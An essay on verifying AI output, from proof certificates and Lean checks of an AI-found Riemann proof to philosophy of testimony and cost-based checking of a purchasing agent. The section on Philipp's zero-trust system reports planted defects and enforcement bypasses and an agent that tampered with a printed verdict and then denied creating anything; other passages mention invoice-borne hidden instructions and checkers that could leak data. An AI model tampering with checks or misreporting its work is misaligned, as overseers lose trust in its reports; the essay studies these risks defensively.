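Most problems have no shortcut like Freivalds' test, but for many of them the producer can supply a *certificate*, extra evidence that lets a simple checker confirm the answer. Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and their colleagues developed *certifying algorithms*, which return a certificate with every answer. They did so partly because a program in LEDA, their own software library, had wrongly reported that a network couldn't be drawn on paper without lines crossing.

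Suppose the factory needs 100 pump housings. Supplier A charges $40 each and can make 60, while supplier B charges $50 each and can make 80. The purchasing agent proposes buying 60 from A and 40 from B for $4,400, and claims that no split is cheaper. A clerk can confirm the total with a calculator, but the claim about all other splits needs an argument, which serves as the certificate. All 100 housings would cost $5,000 at B's price, and each one bought from A instead saves $10. A can make at most 60, so the saving is at most $600 and no split can cost less than $4,400. Similar problems with thousands of suppliers and limits have certificates of the same kind, with a number for each limit. These certificates take the prices and capacities as given, and they can't show whether A's housings leak.

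Claims that something doesn't exist are the ones that most need certificates. A SAT solver is a program that takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy them all or reports that there are none. Anyone can check values that the solver found. A report that there are none, which in a security analysis may mean that no attack path exists, gives the user nothing to inspect. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, works through a tiny case with four conditions, called clauses:

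1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The certificate has two steps. Step 5 adds the clause "*x*" and cites clauses 1 and 2. To check it, the checker supposes *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, which breaks clause 2, so *x* has to be true. Step 6 adds the empty clause, which stands for a contradiction, and cites 5, 3 and 4. Since *x* is true by step 5, clause 3 forces *y* to be true, which breaks clause 4, so no values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four clauses.

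A person could try all four combinations of two variables, but 300 variables have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The checker never has to search through them, because each step in the certificate lists which clauses to use and in what order. That keeps the checker small enough for someone to prove it correct. The certificates themselves can be enormous, and the largest that Philipp checked took up 4.6 gigabytes.

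George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to programs from strangers in 1996 and called it *proof-carrying code*. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program must not touch memory outside its own area. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's machine works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof. The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program. Even if somebody alters it on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the machine rejects it, or the altered program is still safe.

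Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq extend this to mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the *kernel* does that checking, so readers don't have to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

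### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Two days later, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody had yet understood it.

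By then, mathematicians already knew the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had certified the proof within a day of its release. The volunteers worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The questions are whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

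The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Alpöge had not written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before. According to the statement, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The exclusion of 1 looks odd because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. An expert reading the statement has to know conventions like this.

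The volunteers then wrote a file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared that statement with the theorem proved in Alpöge's library and found them identical. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the Mathlib files in use matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had changed the definition of the zeta function that the statement uses.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logs the rest of the work. All 175,187 modules compiled. The raw proof, exported as inert data so that no hidden code could interfere with the checks, came to 61.6 gigabytes. A kernel written independently in Rust accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a checker called con-leche did so in just over three minutes on 64. Using several kernels was sensible because Lean's own was found earlier in the year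 to have a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

Older versions of con-leche and a related checker returned no verdict because they didn't support one construction in the proof. That was a false hold, and a newer version resolved it the same day.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company whose model helped find the proof. This would be a serious conflict of interest if anyone had to trust the agent, but anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the export and repeat the checks. Dozens of people also compiled the library themselves and got the same file.

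### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal proofs of ordinary programs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source programs on unusual inputs to see whether they fail.

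Such tests try many inputs but never all of them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team converted the existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine them. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

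The guarantee is narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the guarantee covers 239 test programs running in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal test. A library that reads an invoice total of $11,500 as $1,150 could still meet that guarantee. OpenNET mentions one stronger result, a proof that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

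Even then, the program depends on other software to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random testing of another verified zlib program found a buffer overflow outside the proof's scope, in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs run on.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but is not much reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it. The Ethereum Foundation examined one such claim about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. In their announcement, the developers had assumed, among other things, that memory was consistent and that the mechanism for joining proofs about separate components was sound. They disclosed these assumptions, but a buyer who read only the headline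 would have missed them.

### Distrusting the solver as well

Many program verifiers don't check proofs. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, translates a program and its specification into logical queries and sends them to the solver z3. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" every time, Verus accepts the program. The result therefore depends on z3, a large program that has had dozens of soundness bugs, and an agent rewarded for passing Verus has a reason to find more.

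Philipp set out to make it unnecessary to trust the solver, and had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, do the work. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, while the agents write all the code and proofs, which nobody reads. For each kind of certificate, agents first write a specification in Isabelle, a checker, and a proof that whatever the checker accepts is true. Other agents usually then write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus. Once reviewers approve a specification, software prevents changes by the agents working from it. A separate agent rebuilds and retests everything from a clean copy, since an agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count. Each product comes with a list of everything its user still has to trust.

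This design is circular, because the fast checkers rely on Verus, which relies on z3. Philipp's agents modified z3 to write a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer, then checked every answer that Verus had used to verify the checkers. All 3,726 queries passed, 3,710 of them with two checkers and the other 16 through a separate route for bit-level arithmetic. The checking took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the verification. All the code, three checkers and 17 small examples, was Philipp's own, so other people's programs may not do as well. In a second test, with a solver called clingo that can look for attacks or for the cheapest configuration, 15,662 of 15,693 runs produced certificates that both checkers accepted. The other 31 produced no valid certificate.

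Comparing existing tools with the new checkers and other independent tests revealed faults in three proof checkers and five solvers. One of the proof checkers, drat-trim, reads −010 as −8 because it treats a leading zero as marking base eight, as some programming languages do. It can therefore wrongly detect a contradiction and certify a false claim. Z3 and three other solvers reported some satisfiable problems as unsatisfiable. One of them, clasp, also reported an optimum when a better solution existed.

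The fifth solver, Sundance, failed in a stranger way. Given a script that states *x* = 1, withdraws it, and then states *x* = 2, it kept both statements and correctly proved that they contradict each other. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof, which was valid but for a different problem from the one in the script. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself rather than rely on the solver's version of it.

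Philipp also attacked the whole system. Agents instructed to deceive it refused or stopped, so Philipp planted a fixed set of defects instead.

| Planted defect | Number | Passed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a false claim | 5 | 0 |
| Error in translating a program into queries | 39 | 0 |
| Edit to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden shortcut in a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 |
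| Tampering with the printed verdict | 3 | 3 |

The checkers and the translation validator stopped all 44 attacks aimed at them. The ordinary software around them, meant to enforce the rules, let through 14 of 17. For example, it blocked a change to a protected file made in an editor but not the same change made with a shell command. In another case, the checker correctly rejected a proof, but the altered program printed "verified". After repairs, the system stopped every planted defect, though Philipp points out that the repairs were designed for those same defects. Before the autonomous attacks ended, one agent tampered with the printed verdict and then reported that it had created nothing.

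This approach still requires trusting the Isabelle kernel, several compilers, the part of Verus that first interprets a Rust program, the enforcement software, and about 8,500 lines of code for reading inputs and printing results that no person has read. The enforcement software runs under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable it. Most importantly, the specifications must be trusted, and a person has to review about 5,100 lines of them, compared with roughly 132,000 lines of proofs and Rust that the agents wrote.

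That is a large reduction, but the remaining lines are difficult. One specification, for how Verus's queries should behave, failed four of its six independent reviews, each time after the agents' own tests had reported complete success. The reviewers were mostly copies of the same model, so they may share blind spots. The account covers a single run of a system Philipp designed. Anyone can rerun the final checks, but nobody could repeat the way the agents built the system. As Philipp acknowledges, zero trust moves trust rather than removing it.

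### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for checking only the result assumes that checking an answer takes less work than finding it. In December 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave this as a reason for optimism about supervising AI. One of his examples was that shoppers can compare phones without being able to build one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, published the same month. He traced the intuition to NP, which computer scientists define as the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Because NP is defined that way, the ease of checking solutions within it is no evidence about problems outside it.

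Checking a result can be harder than producing it. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Claims about everything an opponent might do can be similarly hard to check. A locksmith may find it easier to build a good lock than to establish that no burglar can pick a given one.

Wentworth also gave the example of a portable air conditioner with one hose, which blows indoor air out of the house and so draws warm air in through the gaps. Many buyers never notice this and rate the machine highly. Some people disputed how much cooling this wastes, but few buyers could measure it.

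One reply is that a checker doesn't have to judge every possible answer, because it can refuse any that comes without a certificate. No method can determine, for every program, whether it stops, but a firm can accept only programs that come with a proof that they do. Philipp's checkers work this way, and wrongly refusing a good certificate reduces their coverage but never lets a false claim through. Another reply comes from *interactive proofs*, in which the checker asks the producer random questions, as in Blum and Kannan's test of the two networks. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by others, proved that a checker with modest computing power can use this method to verify answers to any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. That includes many claims about every possible move by an opponent. However, the producer may need astronomical computing power to answer the questions.

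Wentworth is right about the general claim, and the replies don't really contradict him. They show that a firm can often make checking easy by choosing what it will accept. The firm gives up little by doing this when the agent can rewrite a rejected program until the proof goes through. It helps much less when the factory needs pump housings by March and no supplier can prove it will still be in business.

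People in this debate often cite the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Here "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The question was still open in early December 2026. If the answer is no, some problems have solutions that are harder to find than to check. If it is yes, that gap largely closes, but checking a stranger's answer is just as quick as before. Either way, a decision can't be checked if nobody can write down what a correct one looks like.

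In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables in each clause, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow discusses the refutations in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). They mean that finding a solution is easier than most experts had assumed, but it may still be hard. A method that took 2 to the power of √*n* steps for *n* variables would also refute the hypothesis, yet it would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables. Checking proposed values still takes one pass through the clauses. The refutations also leave open whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate, which most researchers doubt.

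### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard's post on Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No proof of it will compile, which at least exposes the mistake. A misstatement that happens to be true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because its proof compiles and the mistake can go unnoticed.

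Lean code can also prove less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code attached. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper.

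The Riemann hypothesis was close to the best case because its statement was famous and compact, and experts had examined it before anyone had a proof. The company Axiom's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, but a mathematician would need to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to read the formal statement. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

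Specifications for software are worse. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of Lean programming problems in which each specification is supposed to match an English description. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. These are short exercises whose creators were trying to be precise. A purchasing department's rule that the agent should pay only "valid" invoices would be harder to specify precisely.

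A specification can also be correct but incomplete in a way that allows sabotage. One of Philipp's requires the formula to be unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts a certificate. A checker could meet this requirement and still secretly copy its input to an outsider, or refuse valid certificates whenever it received a hidden signal. Philipp built no such checker, but the system has no proof or test for either behavior, and only a person reading the specification could notice the omission.

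### Proving which model ran, and on what data

If nobody can specify a good decision, a firm might settle for proof that the right model made it. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to show this. The strictest is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. One system takes up to 15 minutes to prove a complete run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Another takes 150 seconds for each token of an 8-billion-parameter model, so a 200-token decision would take more than eight hours.

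A method that needs less computation accepts the output unless somebody challenges it within a set period, which works as long as at least one honest party is checking. The fastest method uses a sealed area of a processor that signs a statement of what it ran. The firm then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have broken into such areas. Xia and colleagues conclude that none of these methods yet gives large language models guarantees strong enough for high-stakes autonomous work.

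Even a free and instant proof would show only that a specific model produced the output from the input it was given. It would expose a vendor that had swapped in a cheaper model, or anyone who altered the output afterwards. But if a forged invoice led the purchasing agent to pay a thief, the proof would still be valid, because the model did produce that decision from that text.

Proofs about data have a similar gap. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which one agent proves to another that a private number satisfies a rule, such as an order being below a client's limit, without revealing the number. The agent first creates a *commitment*, a coded value that hides the number and prevents the agent from changing it later. A proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1 millisecond to check. Even a hijacked agent can't produce a valid proof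 of a false statement about the committed number.

But the agent chooses what to commit. If the order is for $11,500 and the agent commits $1,150, it can still produce a valid proof that the committed amount is below a $10,000 limit. Gopalakrishna calls the missing guarantee that the committed value matches the original *source integrity*, and considers its absence a more serious obstacle than the computation the proofs require. Gopalakrishna prefers to put the software that makes the proofs next to the original database, so that the agent never handles the number. Gopalakrishna also designed a version in which secure hardware certifies that a specific program read the value, and tested it with a simulated authority.

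Either remedy can tie a proof to what the database contains, but someone still has to enter the right figure. If a supplier promises delivery in four weeks but knows it will take ten, the firm can record the promise faithfully, and the agent can prove that the recorded date meets the deadline.

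## The case that distrust cannot be the general rule

When a supplier promises delivery in four weeks and the firm enters that date in its database, the firm is taking the supplier's word. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, and they count anything people tell one another as testimony. Those who think distrust cannot be a general rule point out that much of what anyone knows comes from testimony, including the knowledge people use to check claims.

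### Taking someone's word

David Hume argued in 1748 that we believe witnesses because experience has taught us that the facts usually match their reports. On this view, *reductionism*, testimony gives no support of its own, so a listener needs independent reasons, drawn from observation, memory and inference, to think the speaker reliable. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. He thought we may rely on other people's words much as we rely on our eyes, unless we have a reason for doubt. C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge defended versions of this *default entitlement* in the 1990s.

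Reductionism has a problem if it requires a listener to confirm that people generally tell the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the standard objection. I might check what Alice says by asking Bill, but then I need to know that Bill is reliable, so I ask Carly. To check Carly, I have to go back to Alice or Bill, or find a fourth person. I can't rely only on my own observations either, because I don't have time to confirm enough history, medicine and biology myself.

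Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, accepts that nobody can confirm testimony as a whole, since children get their language and their first picture of the world by simply believing adults, but she denies that anybody needs to. A listener needs evidence only about this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. In her analysis, a speaker is trustworthy about a statement if she makes it sincerely and is competent on the matter, meaning that if she sincerely said it, it would be true.

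The listener should watch throughout for signs of insincerity or error, but doesn't have to vet every speaker as a security service would. If there are no such signs, Fricker lets the listener assume that the speaker is sincere, and competent about everyday matters such as what she had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often wrong, the listener needs to know something about the speaker's abilities. A buyer who hears "four weeks" from a sales manager should therefore know how the supplier's earlier promises turned out. Fricker calls a right to believe people without such assessment "an epistemic charter for the gullible".

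Monitoring speakers may achieve less than she supposes. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) uses psychological research on how well people detect lies to argue that monitoring speakers is about as reliable as trusting them blindly. Other philosophers and psychologists dispute this. If Michaelian is right, that counts against judging people by their manner, but not against checking their claims against records, as a buyer does when comparing a promised delivery date with past deliveries.

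### What scientists cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that most of a person's beliefs rest on evidence that the person doesn't have. He believed, without having the evidence, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them, and for some he lacked the ability. After struggling with first-year calculus, for example, he doubted that he could ever follow the case for relativity.

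Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational because one person can have good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons. A patient may know that a cardiologist has done the necessary training and research without being able to understand any of it. The patient's evidence is about the cardiologist, not the heart. A patient who asks other doctors whether the cardiologist is any good has, in Hardwig's words, "only extended and refined this reliance".

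Experts are in the same position. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of light produced certain short-lived particles. The experiment was part of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 promising events to find 47 that counted. One participant told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment, and Hardwig adds that many of the authors wouldn't know how a given number in the paper had been worked out. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require.

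No one could have avoided this dependence by working alone, because the result would have been out of date long before one person finished. Scientists don't usually repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it looks wrong. Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself about everything is a "romantic ideal", and that anyone who tried it would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs.

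This is a stronger objection to universal distrust than the cost of checking. A firm with unlimited money could hire more people to check, but it would then depend on those people. Hardwig's example doesn't show blind trust, though, because the scientists in it chose their collaborators, argued about the analysis before publishing, and expected another group to produce a better measurement within three years.

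### The regress of checkers

The argument against distrusting everything takes five steps:

1. Suppose that nobody may rely on anything until a check has passed it.
2. Every check needs a checker, such as a person, a program or a measuring instrument.
3. Accepting the result means relying on the checker, so another check must pass the checker first.
4. The chain of checks therefore goes on for ever, returns to a checker already in it, or stops at a checker that nobody has checked.
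5. An endless chain never lets anyone rely on anything. A chain that loops back leaves the checkers vouching for one another, with nothing outside the loop to show that any of them is right. A chain that stops breaks the rule in step 1.

So nobody can follow the rule and still rely on anything. A better checker doesn't help, because step 3 applies to it too.

René Descartes tried to end the chain at something that needed no check. In his *Meditations* of 1641, he set aside as if false every belief he could find any reason to doubt. This included what his senses told him and, once he imagined a powerful deceiver, arithmetic as well. He found that he couldn't doubt his own existence, because doubting is a kind of thinking and requires someone to think. To recover the rest of his knowledge, he argued that God exists and is no deceiver, so whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly had to be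 true. Antoine Arnauld objected that the proof of God's existence already relied on clear and distinct perception, which makes the argument a loop like the one in step 5. Even if Descartes had avoided the loop, certainty about one's own existence isn't enough to decide which invoices to pay.

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, prefer Ludwig Wittgenstein's answer that people can doubt anything but not everything at once. A clerk who doubts an invoice trusts the purchase order. If the clerk later doubts the purchase order, the buyer's emails may settle the matter. Each doubt relies on something the clerk isn't doubting at that moment, so Paaßen and colleagues suggest comparing forms of distrust by what the doubter still trusts in each case.

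That suggestion also shows where the regress argument fails. If step 1 requires a check only before relying on an AI agent's decision, step 3 no longer follows, because the checker doesn't have to be an agent. The chain of checks can end at the supplier register, a clerk's phone call to the supplier, or the small kernel of a proof checker. The firm trusted its register and its clerks before it had an agent. They can be wrong, but a hidden instruction in an invoice won't alter the register if neither the agent nor outsiders can write to it. Fricker's reply to the Alice, Bill and Carly problem has the same form. She tests one speaker against other things she already believes, without first proving them all sound.

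The regress argument therefore rules out distrusting everything, but not distrusting one kind of source when people have other ways to check it. Few supporters of default distrust for agents meant more than that. But this reply works only if the checks come from outside the distrusted group. If a second language model reads the same invoice and approves the payment, the firm has relied on another member of that group, and step 3 applies again.

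The distrusted group can also grow. A firm might first distrust one agent that pays invoices, then use other agents to maintain the supplier register, summarise delivery notes and write the code that compares them. Agents already write much of Anthropic's code. Once most of a firm's records have passed through agents, distrusting agents means distrusting almost everything, and the regress becomes a practical problem. Such a firm would have good reason to keep some records that no agent can touch, such as bank statements or a count of the boxes in the warehouse.

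### Does a model testify?

If people are entitled to believe one another by default, they might also be entitled to believe an AI agent, depending partly on whether its output counts as testimony. Fricker's definition of testimony leaves out what she calls the "barometer" approach, in which somebody learns about the world by matching the sounds creatures make with what is happening around them, without treating the creatures as speakers. People can learn about the weather from a barometer, but it doesn't tell them anything in the way a neighbour does.

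Some philosophers think language models are more like barometers than people giving testimony, because the models lack justified beliefs and don't intend to communicate. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, written at Google, leave that question open. They argue that what matters for ethics and safety is how these systems affect people and one another. They also draw on the theory that a sufficiently reliable source can justify belief even if it understands nothing. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, call the models' outputs "testimony-like" because people use them in their own reasoning much as they would use a colleague's remarks.

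On the barometer view, there is no default entitlement. People rely on a barometer because its readings have matched the weather, and an agent would have to earn reliance in the same way. Even if an agent's outputs are testimony, it is doubtful that the entitlement extends to them, because the main arguments for it are about people. Reid argued from human nature, whereas a model's tendency to give true answers depends on how a company trained it. Burge argued that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend to present truths. But a language model can write an intelligible sentence about a delivery that never happened. Karnatak and colleagues cite research showing that people treat fluent, confident wording as a mark of credibility even when it is unrelated to accuracy.

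Another argument for the entitlement is that people would know very little without it, since they usually can't confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy. Fricker rejects this argument even for human speakers. It is weaker still for AI agents, because a firm can test its purchasing agent on last year's invoices, for which it already knows the right answers, whereas a three-year-old has no comparable way to test a parent.

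Even a generous entitlement to trust lapses when there is good reason for doubt. Fricker distinguishes evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that only cancel the presumption of trust. An occasional mistake is neither, because people make mistakes too. But if any supplier can put instructions in front of the purchasing agent, the presumption no longer covers the agent's reports about suppliers, even when nothing is wrong with today's invoice. Somebody who agreed with Reid about people could therefore still insist on checking an agent that reads outsiders' text.

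An entitlement to believe covers only what the agent asserts, such as that the housings arrived on Tuesday. It doesn't cover the agent's decision to pay for them, because a decision is neither true nor false. A clerk could believe everything the agent reported and still disagree with the decision.

### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986. She thought that trust involves depending on another person's goodwill, which is why people feel betrayed when someone breaks it. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock, but they relied on those habits without trusting him to keep them. If he had overslept, he would have inconvenienced them without betraying them.

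Paaßen and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to feel betrayed by a car. Many philosophers conclude that people can rely on machines but can't trust them in Baier's sense, and that "trustworthy AI" is a confused phrase or a marketing phrase. Others think AI systems resemble people closely enough to make the distinction between reliance and trust less clear.

Reliance is the more useful idea for a firm deciding whether to check its agent, because it concerns how likely the agent is to do the job properly. The distinction also removes one argument against checking, which is that distrust can damage relationships between people. An experienced buyer whose manager reopens every order may stop caring about the job, but nobody has shown that an AI purchasing agent resents having its payments checked. The firm may still trust people in Baier's sense, such as the engineers who built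 the agent and the clerks who supervise it, and they can let the firm down.

### Reasons to stop believing an agent

Suppose the purchasing agent recommends a supplier, and the buyer can't follow all its reasons. The buyer could adopt the recommendation anyway. Some philosophers defend deferring to human experts in this way, arguing that if an expert is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will make you wrong more often. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers the same policy for AI systems and rejects it. The system may lack information the user has, and its good record can make people assume it has already taken everything into account. A buyer who heard at a trade fair that the recommended supplier is about to lose its foundry shouldn't ignore this just because the agent is usually right.

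Lange would treat the recommendation as a weighty reason alongside the buyer's own. The buyer should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four circumstances:

- The question falls outside the area in which somebody has validated the system.
- The system shows a systematic bias or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
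- The buyer has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify for even this much deference. Those that come close include medical imaging systems with a narrow task, thorough clinical testing and a way for doctors to question odd results. By that standard, the purchasing agent might qualify for matching invoices with orders, because a firm can test it on known cases. Deference would be harder to justify when the agent chooses suppliers, because nobody learns how the rejected ones would have performed.

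Karnatak and colleagues ask what the buyer can do with a particular output. They say the system should be accurate and should make clear both its limits and what the buyer ought to do about them. The buyer should be able to see which evidence supports each claim and to challenge the answer. The system should also take into account what its users and the people affected know from experience. If any of these is missing, the buyer has a reason not to rely on the recommendation, even when it is correct. That seems too strict for routine matters, where a long record of correct answers can be enough reason to rely on the system, but Karnatak and colleagues are writing about high-stakes work such as medicine and law. Marchal and colleagues similarly ask for demonstrated competence, claims that people can test and, if false, disprove, and good intellectual conduct. A failure in any of these would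 be a reason not to believe the agent.

Hardwig argues that a layman can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert on the grounds that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These objections matter less between experts, because they can test each other's arguments and detect bias. This helps explain why supporters of checking results can ignore the source. A certificate puts the buyer in the position of a fellow expert, at least for the claim it covers. Without one, the buyer is a layman and has to ask who trained the agent and who could have influenced it.

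Paaßen and colleagues also consider the interests of whoever uses the system. In their example, a health insurer scores people's risk of illness with a model that has passed every certification. A customer may still reasonably distrust the score, because the insurer profits when the model overestimates the risk. A supplier could likewise distrust a firm's purchasing agent that keeps finding reasons to delay payment, and no test done on the firm's behalf would address that concern.

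Paaßen and colleagues call this kind of distrust healthy when it is justified by something such as experience of the task or the technology. They include the unease a person feels before being able to say what is wrong. An engineer who has bought castings for 20 years can give a reason for doubting a quotation, while a new clerk may have only the unease. Unease alone is enough to justify a second look, but hardly enough to reject the supplier. They also describe psychological findings that a distrustful frame of mind makes people better at resisting false information but more likely to disbelieve true information, much as a stricter automatic check produces fewer false passes and more false holds.

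### A rule about acting

Supporters of default distrust can answer much of this by saying that their rule applies to actions, not beliefs. A clerk can be sure that an invoice is genuine and still wait for it to be verified before paying. Descartes, by contrast, confined his doubts to his beliefs. He could doubt everything because his actions didn't depend on it, and in daily life he went on obeying the law and following ordinary opinion.

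This is a good answer to the charge that default distrust is irrational. Hardwig and Reid defend a person's right to believe others, and a person can delay a payment without giving up that right. But the regress applies to actions as well as beliefs. When a payment goes out because a check passed, the firm has acted on the checker's result, and somewhere in the chain of checks it has to act on a result that nothing else has checked. A firm can follow the rule only if it decides where the checking stops, and it should have a reason for stopping there.

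Hardwig's warning about crude judgement also still applies. If the only available checker knows less than the agent, holding a decision for approval can make it worse. For example, a manager might reject a sound recommendation because its reasoning is hard to follow. Requiring the check makes sense only if the checker can contribute something, such as a record the agent didn't see or knowledge of what the factory needs.

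The objection is strongest where an agent's output affects people as soon as they believe it. Suppose a buyer asks an agent to find pump housings and receives a shortlist of three suppliers with a paragraph about each. The firm can hold the order until somebody approves it, but by then the buyer has already relied on the agent for which suppliers exist, what they charge and why the others didn't make the list. The buyer therefore needs a reason to believe the shortlist, such as the agent's record on similar searches or a few enquiries made without the agent.

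## The case for checking in proportion to stakes and track record

A buyer who doubts an agent's shortlist can phone a few suppliers. That takes an afternoon, which is worth spending on a three-year contract but not on a box of gloves. Supporters of proportionate checking think firms should decide on every check this way, and carry it out when the loss it would prevent outweighs the time and money it takes.

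### When a check pays for itself

The rule given at the outset for when a check pays comes from comparing two average costs. Without a check, a decision costs the firm *p* × *L*, the chance that it is bad times the loss if it is. With a check, the firm pays the price *c*, plus *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* for the bad decisions that the check misses and (1 − *p*) × *f* × *h* for the good ones it stops. Checking is cheaper when these three costs come to less than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to the earlier rule:

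*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *h*

For example, a firm's agent might get 1% of payments wrong. A check costs €6, catches 90% of bad payments, and wrongly stops 5% of good ones, at €20 each. Checking a payment therefore costs an average of €6 + 0.99 × 0.05 × €20, or €6.99. It prevents an average loss of 0.009 × *L*, where *L* is the loss from a bad payment, so checking saves money once *L* exceeds about €777. If a bad payment loses the whole invoice, errors and checks together cost the firm an average of €3 on a €300 invoice if it is unchecked and €7.29 if it is checked. For a €5,000 invoice, the average is €50 unchecked and €11.99 checked.

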